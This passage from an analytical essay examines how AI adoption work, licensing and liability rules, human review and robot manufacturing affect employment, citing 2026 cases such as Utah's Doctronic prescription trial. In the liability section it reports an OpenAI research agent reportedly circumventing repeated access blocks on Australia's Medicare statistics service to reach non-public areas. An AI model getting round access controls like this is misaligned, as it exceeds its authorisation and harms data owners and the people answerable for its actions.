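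Safety is a large part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it did well in Epic's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that knows this will test the next tool slowly, however well it scores. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that early figures on AI use exaggerate how much has changed. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

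They expect a growing share of human work to be telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. They think companies will want this because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and they think regulation should reinforce it. So their forecast is partly a recommendation, which companies could ignore.

If Patel is right, use of a much better model should spread within months of its release, and adoption workers should become less necessary as it does. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the model will have to wait for approvals, trials and retraining, and the people who manage those steps will stay busy.

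Some of the 2026 evidence counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. They wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering "appears to be modest", which is hard to reconcile with the Bun and GitHub projects. AI companies' revenue, which Patel uses as his measure, has grown several times over since he wrote but is still far short of trillions. That doesn't settle much, because both sides expected it. The fact that programming changed first is also consistent with both explanations. It fits Patel's because code is easy to check, and Narayanan and Kapoor's because programmers can start using a new tool without another department's permission.

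Companies differ in how they handle code once AI has written it. Sumner could decide to merge a million new lines himself, while at Uber the teams that own the code have to review the agents' changes. Better AI might shorten these reviews, but companies also review their best engineers' code, so human-level ability alone wouldn't end them. Patel's argument therefore seems stronger for the technical half of adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor's for large companies in regulated businesses.

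A new company can also avoid most of the difficulty of adopting AI. A start-up insurer that builds its claims process around AI has no old routines to change and no sceptical department to win over. If it takes customers from older insurers, AI will spread through the industry with much less adoption work than expected. Licences and capital requirements would slow this down in insurance, but established marketing agencies and translation firms have little such protection from new competitors.

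### Which obstacles does better AI weaken?

People who expect adoption work to last usually mention unwritten knowledge, access and office politics, customers' distrust of vendors, and the uses that each new model makes possible. Better AI affects these differently.

**Unwritten knowledge** is the obstacle that better AI weakens most, because much of it leaves traces. If one handler always asks a certain builder for a second invoice, an AI that reads 50,000 old claim files could notice the pattern and ask her why. Patel and his opponents agree that today's AI lacks this knowledge but disagree about whether AI could learn it without years of real use. Staff may also not want to explain what they know. Meta's employees objected to software that recorded their keystrokes, and a handler who thinks she is training her replacement can just say that she uses her judgment.

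**Access and politics** are much less sensitive to ability. An AI could write the security assessment for the legal department in an hour instead of a week. But a department head who expects to lose half her staff has the same reasons to delay the project whether the AI is good or excellent, and perhaps stronger ones if it is excellent. A more capable agent can also do more damage with the same permissions, so security staff may take longer to approve it. A long record of safe use elsewhere would help, though it would take time to build up. (Who has the authority to approve the agent, and who takes the blame if it fails, is partly a legal matter.)

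**Distrust of vendors** mostly affects who employs the adoption workers. In *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, Andrew Ng, founder of the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, says that fitting a general model to a particular business takes a lot of work. But he expects companies to accept a few of a vendor's engineers and want far more of their own. He thinks forward deployed engineers (FDEs) are useful but won't be the main AI job. His own organisations hire FDEs and "far more AI Engineers", who build applications with AI components and use AI coding agents.

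Ng also reports that clients struggle to find FDEs who don't favour one vendor's product. He advises companies to stay able to switch AI services, because nobody knows which will be best in a year, and a vendor's engineers tend to make switching harder. This is good advice for the insurer, though Ng isn't neutral either, since his company sells courses to aspiring AI engineers. He also expects the AI engineer's role to split into more specialised ones, as the general software engineer's did.

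Better AI could make this distrust matter less. If GitHub can port 800,000 lines of code for $120,000 of AI use, an insurer should also be able to move its claims software from one vendor's AI to another's more cheaply than before, so it would have less to fear from letting a vendor in. The same AI agents would also let the insurer's own small team do work that once required the vendor's engineers. In both cases, distrust would do little to protect the total amount of human work.

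**New uses** are the only item on the list that better AI strengthens. A model that can only read invoices is useful for small claims, while a better one might handle appeals, fraud and large commercial losses. Each of those uses needs its own permissions and tests. The newsletter post *FDE 101* describes forward-deployed engineering as a partnership with the customer that "never ends", and puts average yearly spending per customer at about $4 million for Palantir and $1.2 million for the next-highest software company. Those payments cover software as well as people, but they suggest that a good first project can lead to many more.

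The software rewrites also show how lower costs create work. Sumner says his team would never have had three engineers spend a year porting Bun, and would realistically have kept fixing the same kinds of bugs instead. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that GitHub's rewrite wasn't affordable before agents either. So nobody would have worked the 690 days that AI saved on Bun, and the project created at least 11 days of skilled human work that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

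### How many more projects would it take?

New uses of AI can keep adoption workers busy only if the number of deployments grows fast enough to offset the hours AI cuts from each one. If AI cuts the hours per deployment by 80%, the number of deployments has to rise fivefold to keep total hours level. If it only triples, total hours fall to 60% of the original (3 × 0.2). Further cuts are increasingly hard to offset. A 90% cut requires a tenfold rise in deployments, and a 95% cut requires a twentyfold rise.

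AI will probably reduce some kinds of work more than others. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a deployment takes 1,000 hours, with 600 spent on technical work and 400 on permissions, decisions and persuading people. If AI reduced only the technical work, it could save at most 600 hours, and the other 400 would remain.

| | Technical hours per project | Organisational hours per project | Total per project | Rise in projects needed to keep total hours level | Total hours if one project becomes three |
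|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | none | 3,000 |
| AI cuts only technical work, by 95% | 30 | 400 | 430 | 2.3 times | 1,290 |
| AI cuts all work by 80% | 120 | 80 | 200 | 5 times | 600 |

In the middle row, total adoption work grows by 29%, from 1,000 hours to 1,290, when the number of projects triples. Technical hours fall from 600 to 90, while organisational hours rise from 400 to 1,200. An engineer who can only connect systems would therefore lose most of her work even as total adoption work grew, while someone who can get a claims department to change its habits would have three times as much. Employers hiring FDEs today pay for both skills together, so their adverts don't show how they would value organisational skill alone.

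The number of projects grows only if customers respond to the lower price. If labour were the whole cost of a deployment, an 80% cut in hours would cut the price by 80%. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, the number of projects would then rise about elevenfold, and total hours would more than double. But customers also pay for software and computing, which limits how far the price falls. If labour is half the cost, the price falls by only 40%, projects rise to about 2.2 times their original number at the same elasticity, and total hours fall by 57%.

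A fivefold rise is plausible in the early years of a technology. Adverts for FDEs on Indeed rose about eightfold in the year to April 2026, while AI was getting much better at writing code, so demand has so far grown faster than any savings in hours. A fivefold rise is harder later, because once half of all firms have an AI system for claims, the number of firms with one can only double. The rest of the rise has to come from more uses in each firm or from repeated rebuilding, and a second use often needs fewer hours because the data links and permissions from the first are already in place.

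AWS's planned 45-day projects, with five or six engineers each, provide a baseline for tracking this change. On a five-engineer project, an 80% cut in hours would leave one person working for the same 45 days. If AWS starts sending one engineer but the projects still take 45 days, AI will have replaced most of the engineers, while the customers' organisations will still determine how long the work takes. If one engineer can finish in a week or two, Patel's explanation will look much more plausible, and the prospects will improve for any insurer that has been waiting for deployment to get cheaper.

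## Does legal liability keep people in the work?

Suppose the insurer's AI can now settle small water-damage claims as accurately as an experienced handler. The insurer may still keep a person to approve each payment, for reasons that people loosely call "liability". There are four of them:

- A law can reserve an act, such as writing a prescription, for people with a licence.
- A rule can let AI do the work but require a person to review it.
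- A firm can pay for a reviewer that no rule demands, because it fears a lawsuit.
- Staff, customers or courts may want somebody with the authority to decide, whom they can sue, dismiss or blame if the decision turns out badly.

Better AI weakens some of these reasons much faster than others. The reasons also protect very different numbers of jobs. For example, a law that keeps one person in the process may not protect the jobs of the other ninety-nine who used to do the work.

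### Work that only a licensed person may do

A licensing law protects a job for as long as it stays in force, however good AI becomes. Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to hire a registered accounting firm to audit their accounts, and the firm has to name the partner who led the audit. US states generally forbid engineers to seal drawings they neither prepared nor supervised. In August 2025, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act reserved therapy for licensed professionals. Under the act, therapists can use AI for scheduling and notes, but they can't let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

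The amount of work such a law protects depends on which act it reserves for a person. An Illinois therapist has to hold the conversation herself, so an hour of therapy still takes an hour of her time. An audit partner has to sign one opinion, and her firm must do enough work to support it, but software can do much of the checking that junior auditors used to do.

Licensing laws can also outlast their original purpose. 80,000 Hours points out that doctors and lawyers control certification in their fields and are a powerful lobby, so they could block AI there. Doctors in Utah have tried to block it but have so far failed.

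### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026 Utah let an AI system from the company Doctronic take part in renewing prescriptions. This was the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. But Utah has a "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials waive state laws for companies with promising technology (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The federal drug regulator has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

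A patient chooses from about 190 drugs, answers some questions and pays $4. The AI can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

Members of the state's medical licensing board learned about the programme from the news. Eleven of them asked the state to halt it, and the state refused (KUER, *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). In October Utah approved three more health pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

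Seven months into the trial, doctors were still doing a lot of the work. A licensed practitioner has to authorise every renewal during the first phase, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quotes Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle saying there were still "doctors in the loop". To leave that phase, the system has to renew at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes (Deseret News, 2026), or 2,250 in total. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article by Azra Bihorac in the newsletter Nonalgorithmic. If those are the renewals that count, Doctronic had completed at most about a quarter of the number it needed.

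Accounts of the next phase differ. Bihorac says doctors review the next 1,000 requests in each class after the AI has acted on them, while Fierce Healthcare says they check a 10% sample. In both accounts, doctors eventually see only a small part of the work, so a state can remove a licensing barrier in stages without repealing the law behind it.

### Rules that require a person to check

The best-known rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*).

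This protects jobs less than it sounds, because Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a list, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even that requirement may not apply in policing and border control if the law treats it as disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, one person could oversee thousands of decisions if that suits the level of risk.

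The rule also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The rule probably wouldn't cover the insurer's claims system at all, because the list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not settling claims for water damage to homes.

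California's rule is narrower and stricter. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer can't refuse, delay or change a treatment as medically unnecessary unless a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional makes that decision. Insurers can still let software approve requests. If 90% of requests are easy approvals, the law preserves human work on the remaining 10%.

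Neither of these rules settles what a proper check is, and a person who clicks "approve" 400 times an hour could be said to have reviewed 400 decisions. Utah has drafted an answer for medicine. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft, which the state's AI office posted on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. It has no bill number yet and could change. For a review to count as meaningful, a licensed provider has to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to reject it. Five practices wouldn't count:

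- spot-checking some of the AI's decisions
- looking at a decision only once the patient has received it
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork was filled in, and nothing more
- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- relying on a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each case

The last item on this list would do the most to keep people employed, because it would stop a hospital from meeting the rule with one exhausted doctor, though the draft sets no numerical limit on cases per hour. The draft would also still let systems act without meaningful review under a sandbox agreement like Doctronic's.

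### Reviewers as protection against lawsuits

Where no rule requires a human reviewer, a firm can compare the cost of a review with the damages it prevents. Suppose a review costs $20, an uncaught mistake costs the firm $5,000 on average, and the reviewer catches half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, each review saves an average of $50 (half of 2% of $5,000), so the firm should pay for it. If the AI improves until it is wrong in 0.2% of cases, each review saves an average of $5, so the firm should drop it. The review saves more than it costs only while the AI's error rate is above 0.8%.

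So liability on its own protects reviewers' jobs only until AI becomes reliable enough, and the reliability needed depends on how much a mistake costs. If a mistake cost $500,000, as it might in medicine, the same $20 review would be worth buying until the AI was wrong in fewer than one case in 12,500.

How jurors view AI may also affect a doctor's liability. In a Brown University experiment that Bihorac describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist still missed it, 72.9% did. That share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

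A second experiment varied how the radiologist worked. About 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A hospital that wanted to reduce this legal risk would have its radiologists read each scan fully without the AI and then look again with it, which is more work than before AI arrived. However, the participants were volunteers judging a written summary, while real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. Hospitals may also decide that the time saved by reading scans only once is worth some extra lawsuits.

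The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue the makers of AI. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. If a hospital's reviewer also missed the mistake, the manufacturer still owes the patient the same amount. The directive gives AI companies a reason to prevent injuries, but they can choose how, and improving the model may be cheaper than employing thousands of reviewers. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a homeowner whose insurer's AI wrongly refused a claim.

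### What insurers will cover

A firm can also buy insurance instead of hiring a reviewer, if an insurer will sell it. Many US insurers base their business policies on standard wording from the data company Verisk. In January 2026 Verisk introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. But since 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London have backed policies, sold through the start-up Armilla, that pay out when an AI tool performs badly. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same article, the law professor Michelle Mello says courts haven't yet worked out who is liable in such cases, mostly because nobody has brought one to court.

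Exclusions give firms a reason to keep human reviewers if their ordinary professional policies still cover work that a person has checked. Once the AI is good, special AI policies can make it cheaper to go without review. In the example where a review costs $20, an AI that is wrong in 0.2% of cases would make mistakes costing an average of $10 per case if nobody reviewed its work. An insurer could profitably cover that risk for $13, so the firm would save $7 on each review it stopped buying. At an error rate of 2%, unreviewed mistakes would cost an average of $100 per case, and no sensible insurer would charge less than that. Using a reviewer would cost only $70 per case, including the mistakes she misses.

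Firms can also limit their liability by contract. Doctronic's terms of service deny that using it creates a doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article summarised by Nonalgorithmic. Utah's agreement with the company preserves patients' legal remedies, but the terms may make those remedies hard to use. A firm that expects to pay less for its mistakes has less financial reason to employ a reviewer.

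### When the company answers for the AI

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of a job disappearing while liability remains. A taxi driver is responsible for how she drives, and when a company such as Waymo removes her, the company becomes responsible for the car. California requires companies that test or run driverless cars to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages, and a state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send notices of traffic violations to the car's manufacturer. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives. These laws made it clearer whom to sue when a car has no driver.

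In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority also authorised Garfield.Law in 2025, a law firm that relies mainly on AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims courts. The regulator didn't license the software, and named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces. The firm must carry professional insurance, and the system needs the client's approval before each step. The AI can't suggest case law, because the regulator considered the risk of invented cases too high. A solicitor is therefore still responsible for every case, but can take on far more of them than if she wrote each letter herself.

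Utah's draft would make companies directly responsible. Anyone who controls a medical AI that acts before a clinician reviews it would count as a health care provider and could face a malpractice claim. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them. This would close much of the gap that critics see in the Doctronic trial without putting a doctor back into each renewal.

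Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI does something nobody asked it to do. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when Australia's Medicare statistics service repeatedly blocked its access. The agent reportedly got around the blocks and entered areas that weren't public, according to AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*.

If an employee had done this by hand, the law would have been fairly simple. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person commits an offence if she intentionally accesses restricted data and knows that she has no authorisation. The person who set the research task may not have intended the access or known that it was unauthorised, and an agent isn't a person. The code lets a prosecutor try to show that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the breach, but this is hard to prove. Sparke Helmore, the law firm that published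 *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, is already advising organisations on how criminal and privacy law may apply when an AI system gets into data without human intervention.

Most people would say OpenAI should be responsible for what its agent does, and regulators will probably find ways to enforce that. This would give the company a reason to hire people to set limits on agents and investigate their failures, but not to have someone approve every web page an agent opens, because agents are useful mainly when they don't need that approval.

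### Residual decision rights

Garicano thinks accountable people are needed for a more basic reason than lawsuits. He gives the example of a building contract that sets a completion date in March but doesn't say what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day, so somebody has to decide. Economists, following Oliver Hart and John Moore, use the term *residual decision rights* for the authority to settle what no contract or procedure covers.

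In Garicano's view, a person needs three things to hold these rights. She must know things that people won't write down because sharing them would weaken their bargaining position. Others must be able to sue, dismiss or publicly blame her for the consequences. And the people who lose must accept the decision as legitimate, so he describes meetings as rituals of fairness more than exchanges of information. If the electrician has to wait a day, he wants to have made his case to somebody who will still be there next week and will suffer if the project runs late.

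An AI agent has no career or reputation of its own to lose. Garicano concedes that AI could in principle gain the necessary standing, but he points out that company registers, professional licences and courts that can compel testimony took centuries to build. AI has no equivalents, and until it does, he writes, some human will have to hold the rights that come with that standing.

The driverless taxis suggest a quicker way to assign liability than making an AI a legal person. Legislators didn't have to do that for the car, because people could already sue the company behind it. An AI vendor also has a reputation and future business to protect. A building firm could let an AI schedule the trades and agree in advance to pay anyone who loses money because of a bad schedule. They could then be compensated without a human scheduler, although an electrician might still want a person to complain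 to.

Legitimacy is harder to replace. When the insurer has to decide whether the claims department or the fraud team controls a new AI system, the losing side is unlikely to accept a decision made by software. Settling such disputes is part of the organisational half of adoption work. But it may take very few people. One head of claims can settle disputes for a department of 200, and still could if AI replaced 150 of them. Garicano expects much of the surviving employment to be in work like this, and in jobs whose tasks are hard to separate. His argument shows that organisations will need people who can settle conflicts. To show that they will need many, he would also have to show that conflicts multiply as AI spreads, which may happen but isn't obvious.

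### How well do people catch AI's mistakes?

A human reviewer is worth having only if she notices when the AI is wrong. Article 14 mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans using suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 46%.

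Experience clearly helped, but even the experts answered wrongly more than half the time when the suggestion was bad. The experiment probably makes reviewers look somewhat worse than they are, because nobody's health depended on the answers. But staying alert can be harder in a real hospital, where the AI may rarely make mistakes. If it is wrong once in 500 scans, a radiologist may go for days without seeing an error.

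The Doctronic trial shows how hard it is to measure whether a review is any good. According to Fierce Healthcare, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in its first five months. They asked for more information on the rest, and a second doctor looked at those requests. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. So out of every 100 recommended renewals, the two doctors disagreed with each other on about six and both disagreed with the AI on about three.

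The 97% is also a generous count, because a second doctor looked only at the cases the first had questioned. Nobody knows how many of the other 91 she would have questioned. Both doctors also based their judgments on information the AI had gathered. Some drugs on the list need blood tests to be safe, and the *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers note that public documents don't show that the system has access to a patient's test results. If the AI is missing a worrying blood test result, the reviewer may be missing it too, and agreement between them would prove very little. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

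Some critics think a weak reviewer is worse than none. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert named Walter says that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is looking at it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the reviewer takes the blame and protects the company and its technology, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

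This has already happened in a driverless-car trial. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whom Uber employed to take over if the software failed, wasn't watching the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had also given her the job of watching a machine that nearly always works, which people are known to do badly.

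Such a reviewer has a job for as long as the company needs someone to blame. The job may pay well if qualified people are reluctant to risk their licences. But her employer is paying for her exposure to punishment more than for her skill, so it would have little reason to give her the time or information to do the work properly. Under Utah's draft, a clinician who followed a wrong AI output would be presumed to have met the standard of care, unless the patient showed that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption wouldn't protect the hospital or the developer.

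### How many signers does the law need?

Suppose 100 professionals without AI each handle five cases in an eight-hour day, spending 96 minutes on each. Together they handle 500 cases. If AI drafts the work and each professional can review 50 drafts a day, at just under ten minutes each, ten people can sign all 500. The other 90 are no longer needed, even though a licensed person still signs every case.

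| Time per case | Cases per professional per day | Professionals needed for 500 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 96 minutes, without AI | 5 | 100 |
| 48 minutes | 10 | 50 |
| 24 minutes | 20 | 25 |
| 9.6 minutes | 50 | 10 |
| 9.6 minutes, on one case in ten | 500 | 1 |

The number of jobs therefore depends much more on how thorough the review has to be than on whether the law requires a review. A rule like Utah's that excludes hasty checks could raise the number of signers from ten to 25 or 50. If signers had to review only a 10% sample, as in Fierce Healthcare's account of Doctronic's second phase, one signer would be enough.

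Lower prices could bring in more cases. If the professional's time is the whole cost and the price falls by 90%, an elasticity of 0.5 would raise the caseload to about 1,580 a day, which takes 32 signers. An elasticity of 1.5 would raise it to about 15,800, and the profession would grow to 316 signers. For many legally protected services, elasticity is probably close to 0.5 or lower. A listed company needs one audit a year and wouldn't buy more if the price fell. Therapy and legal advice may be different, because many people who want them can't afford them today. 80,000 Hours has the same doubt about all jobs that keep a person in the loop, and says it remains to be seen whether there will be enough of them to keep wages high.

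Each remaining signer would carry more risk. Suppose the professionals used to make mistakes in 2% of cases, the AI does the same, and reviewers catch half of its mistakes. Clients would suffer five mistakes a day instead of ten. But only ten people would answer for them, so each signer would be responsible for one mistake every two days instead of one every ten days. Her insurance would cost more, and she would have good reason to ask for higher pay.

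Adoption workers have no such protection, because nobody needs a licence to connect an AI system to a claims database. The law can still create work for them. Under Utah's draft, a hospital would have to state six things in writing about every AI tool: which version is running, how much it does before a clinician decides, which patients it is used on, who may act on its output, who hears about failures and who answers the lawyers. A hospital with 40 tools would have 240 answers to keep up to date. AI could draft most of them, but the hospital would still have to find someone willing to answer the lawyers.

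## How long will physical constraints protect human work?

The law can keep a person in a job that software could already do, but in manual work the obstacle to automation is more basic, because software can't pull a cable through a wall. People who expect this to protect workers often treat two separate claims as one: that physical work is hard for AI, and that expanding AI requires physical work. A plumber benefits only because the work is hard to automate, while an electrician who wires data centres also benefits from the demand that AI's expansion creates.

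Demand for data centres raises the electrician's pay only while robots can't do her work. Once they can, that demand benefits robot makers instead. Spending on AI could also fall years before then, leaving her protected, like the plumber, only by robots' inability to do her work.

### Why robots lag behind software

Simulations can't supply the movement data that robots lack either, because it is hard to build virtual environments that are realistic enough. 80,000 Hours points out that companies therefore have to run many real robots, which is expensive.

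A test by the California company Figure suggests how much movement data matters. Its humanoid robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes that were new to them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. So the shortage of movement data looks like a problem that companies can pay to solve. But Figure ran the test itself, and a 56% success rate is still too low for paid cleaning work.

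Homes are hard for robots partly because no two are alike. Repair work is hard for the same reason, but new construction less so. According to *Electricians*, a careers page from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), wiring a new building is often simpler than maintaining an old one because the wires are easier to reach. A new data centre, with its rows of identical equipment, may be easier for a robot to work in than a bathroom from the 1920s. If so, the electricians who benefit most from AI spending could face competition from robots sooner than plumbers do.

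Mistakes are also more harmful in physical work. A coding agent can fail a test fifty times overnight and do no harm, while a robot that misconnects a live cable can kill someone. Small error rates also add up over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

### Where robots stand in late 2026

Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites two research firms, one that counted 19,100 and another that counted just over 22,000. A third firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). A Chinese industry committee claims more than 40,000 for China alone, as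 Tao and Zhang (2026) report in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*. The committee has an obvious interest in a high number. Chinese makers dominate in most of the counts, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports their share as more than 97%.

Even the lowest count for those six months is higher than the 2025 total, which Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, put at about 16,000. But they think most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the machines can't do much useful work. So shipments are a poor guide to how much labour robots have replaced.

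Factory trials are more informative. The Chinese state news agency describes several in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), all with results that the robots' makers supplied:

- Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric for sewing, a hard job for a machine because cloth is soft and slips. They succeed 97% of the time with one type of product and one type of fabric. Aitu estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months.
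- A robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics factory without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds.
- On a line that makes seat-belt parts, the G2 cut the time for one operation from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. At its best, that is 40% more parts an hour than the worker made.

A perfect score on 2,283 tasks is consistent with a true error rate as high as about 0.13% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the robot would make about nine mistakes a day if it ran around the clock. A factory can tolerate that if someone is nearby to fix them. Aitu's general manager says humanoids do single steps well but can't run a whole production flow without people. In other factories, people are still faster, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

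Price is less of an obstacle than it looks, at least in rich countries. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000. If it lasts three years, it costs about $17 an hour working 40 hours a week, or less than $6 an hour working 120, before electricity, repairs and supervision. The median US electrician earns $30.38 an hour, so a humanoid that could do the same job would already be cheaper.

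Todd also expects the cost to fall by about 20% each time production doubles. At that rate, increasing production from 10,000 robots a year to a million would bring the price down to about $23,000. The price may fall faster. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs have recently dropped by 40% a year, about twice the rate the bank had forecast.

### How long would a billion robots take?

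80,000 Hours estimates that automating all manual jobs would take about a billion robots. If factories make one million robots in the first year and double their output every year, the total after n years is (2^n − 1) million, which reaches a billion in about ten years. If output grows by 50% a year instead, the total is 2 × (1.5^n − 1) million, and reaching a billion takes just over fifteen years.

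| Robots made in the first year | Output grows 50% a year | Output doubles every year | Output quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 23 years | 14 years | 8 years |
| 1 million | 15 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 5 million | 11 years | 8 years | 5 years |

The top row is closest to where humanoids are now, based on IDC's count for the first half of 2026. The recent trend is quadrupling every year, but Denain and Rivière don't trust it to continue, because going from hundreds of robots to thousands is much easier than going from hundreds of thousands to millions. Manufacturers make other kinds of robots in much larger numbers, including about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, but most of those were vacuum cleaners.

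If production doubles every year, half of the billion robots, about 512 million, are built in the tenth year. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. At that rate, the tenth year's production would take about a thousand such plants.

(Robots wear out, too. If each lasts five years, that adds only about four months to the fifteen-year case, because most of the robots would still be new. But keeping a billion at work would then take 200 million replacements a year.)

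The part most likely to hold up production is the *reducer*, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slower, stronger one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Six of these are of one type, and only about three million of that type are made a year, so the world could build at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoids used all of them. Denain and Rivière expect this ceiling to rise, because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips and Chinese firms are investing heavily. Building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more elsewhere, although a carmaker could convert an existing plant in under a year.

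Denain and Rivière take most of their historical comparisons from wartime. US fighter plane output grew by 25% a year before the Second World War mobilisation, then nearly tripled every year. Synthetic rubber production started from almost nothing and took four years to scale up, even with government money. If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

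They assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots. Much of the disagreement about speed comes from those two assumptions. A commenter under the LessWrong version of *How quickly could robots scale up* drops both and guesses that superintelligent AI would get production to a billion humanoids a year within about a year. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He cites Waymo, which has self-driving cars but still needs years to build enough of them and get approval to run them.

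A single year is hard to believe, because if the fastest new factory takes six months, a year allows only two rounds of building, however clever the planner. Ten years from the first million seems possible if buyers want the robots badly enough.

All of this describes manual workers as a group, but slow robot manufacturing might protect a well-paid trade for less time. The United States has 821,000 electricians. If each works 40 hours a week and a capable robot could work 120, about 274,000 robots would match all their hours. Factories making 1.5 to 3 million robots a year would build that many in one or two months. Buyers would also use the first robots where labour costs most. So electricians are safe for as long as robots can't do their work, but they might not be for long after that.

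### What the data-centre trades pay

BLS puts the median pay of electricians at $63,190 in May 2025, 24% above the median for all workers. The top tenth earned more than $108,510. Median pay was $61,010 for heating and cooling mechanics and $95,320 for power-line installers and repairers. Most electricians train through a four- or five-year apprenticeship, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year, and most states then require them to pass a test for a licence.

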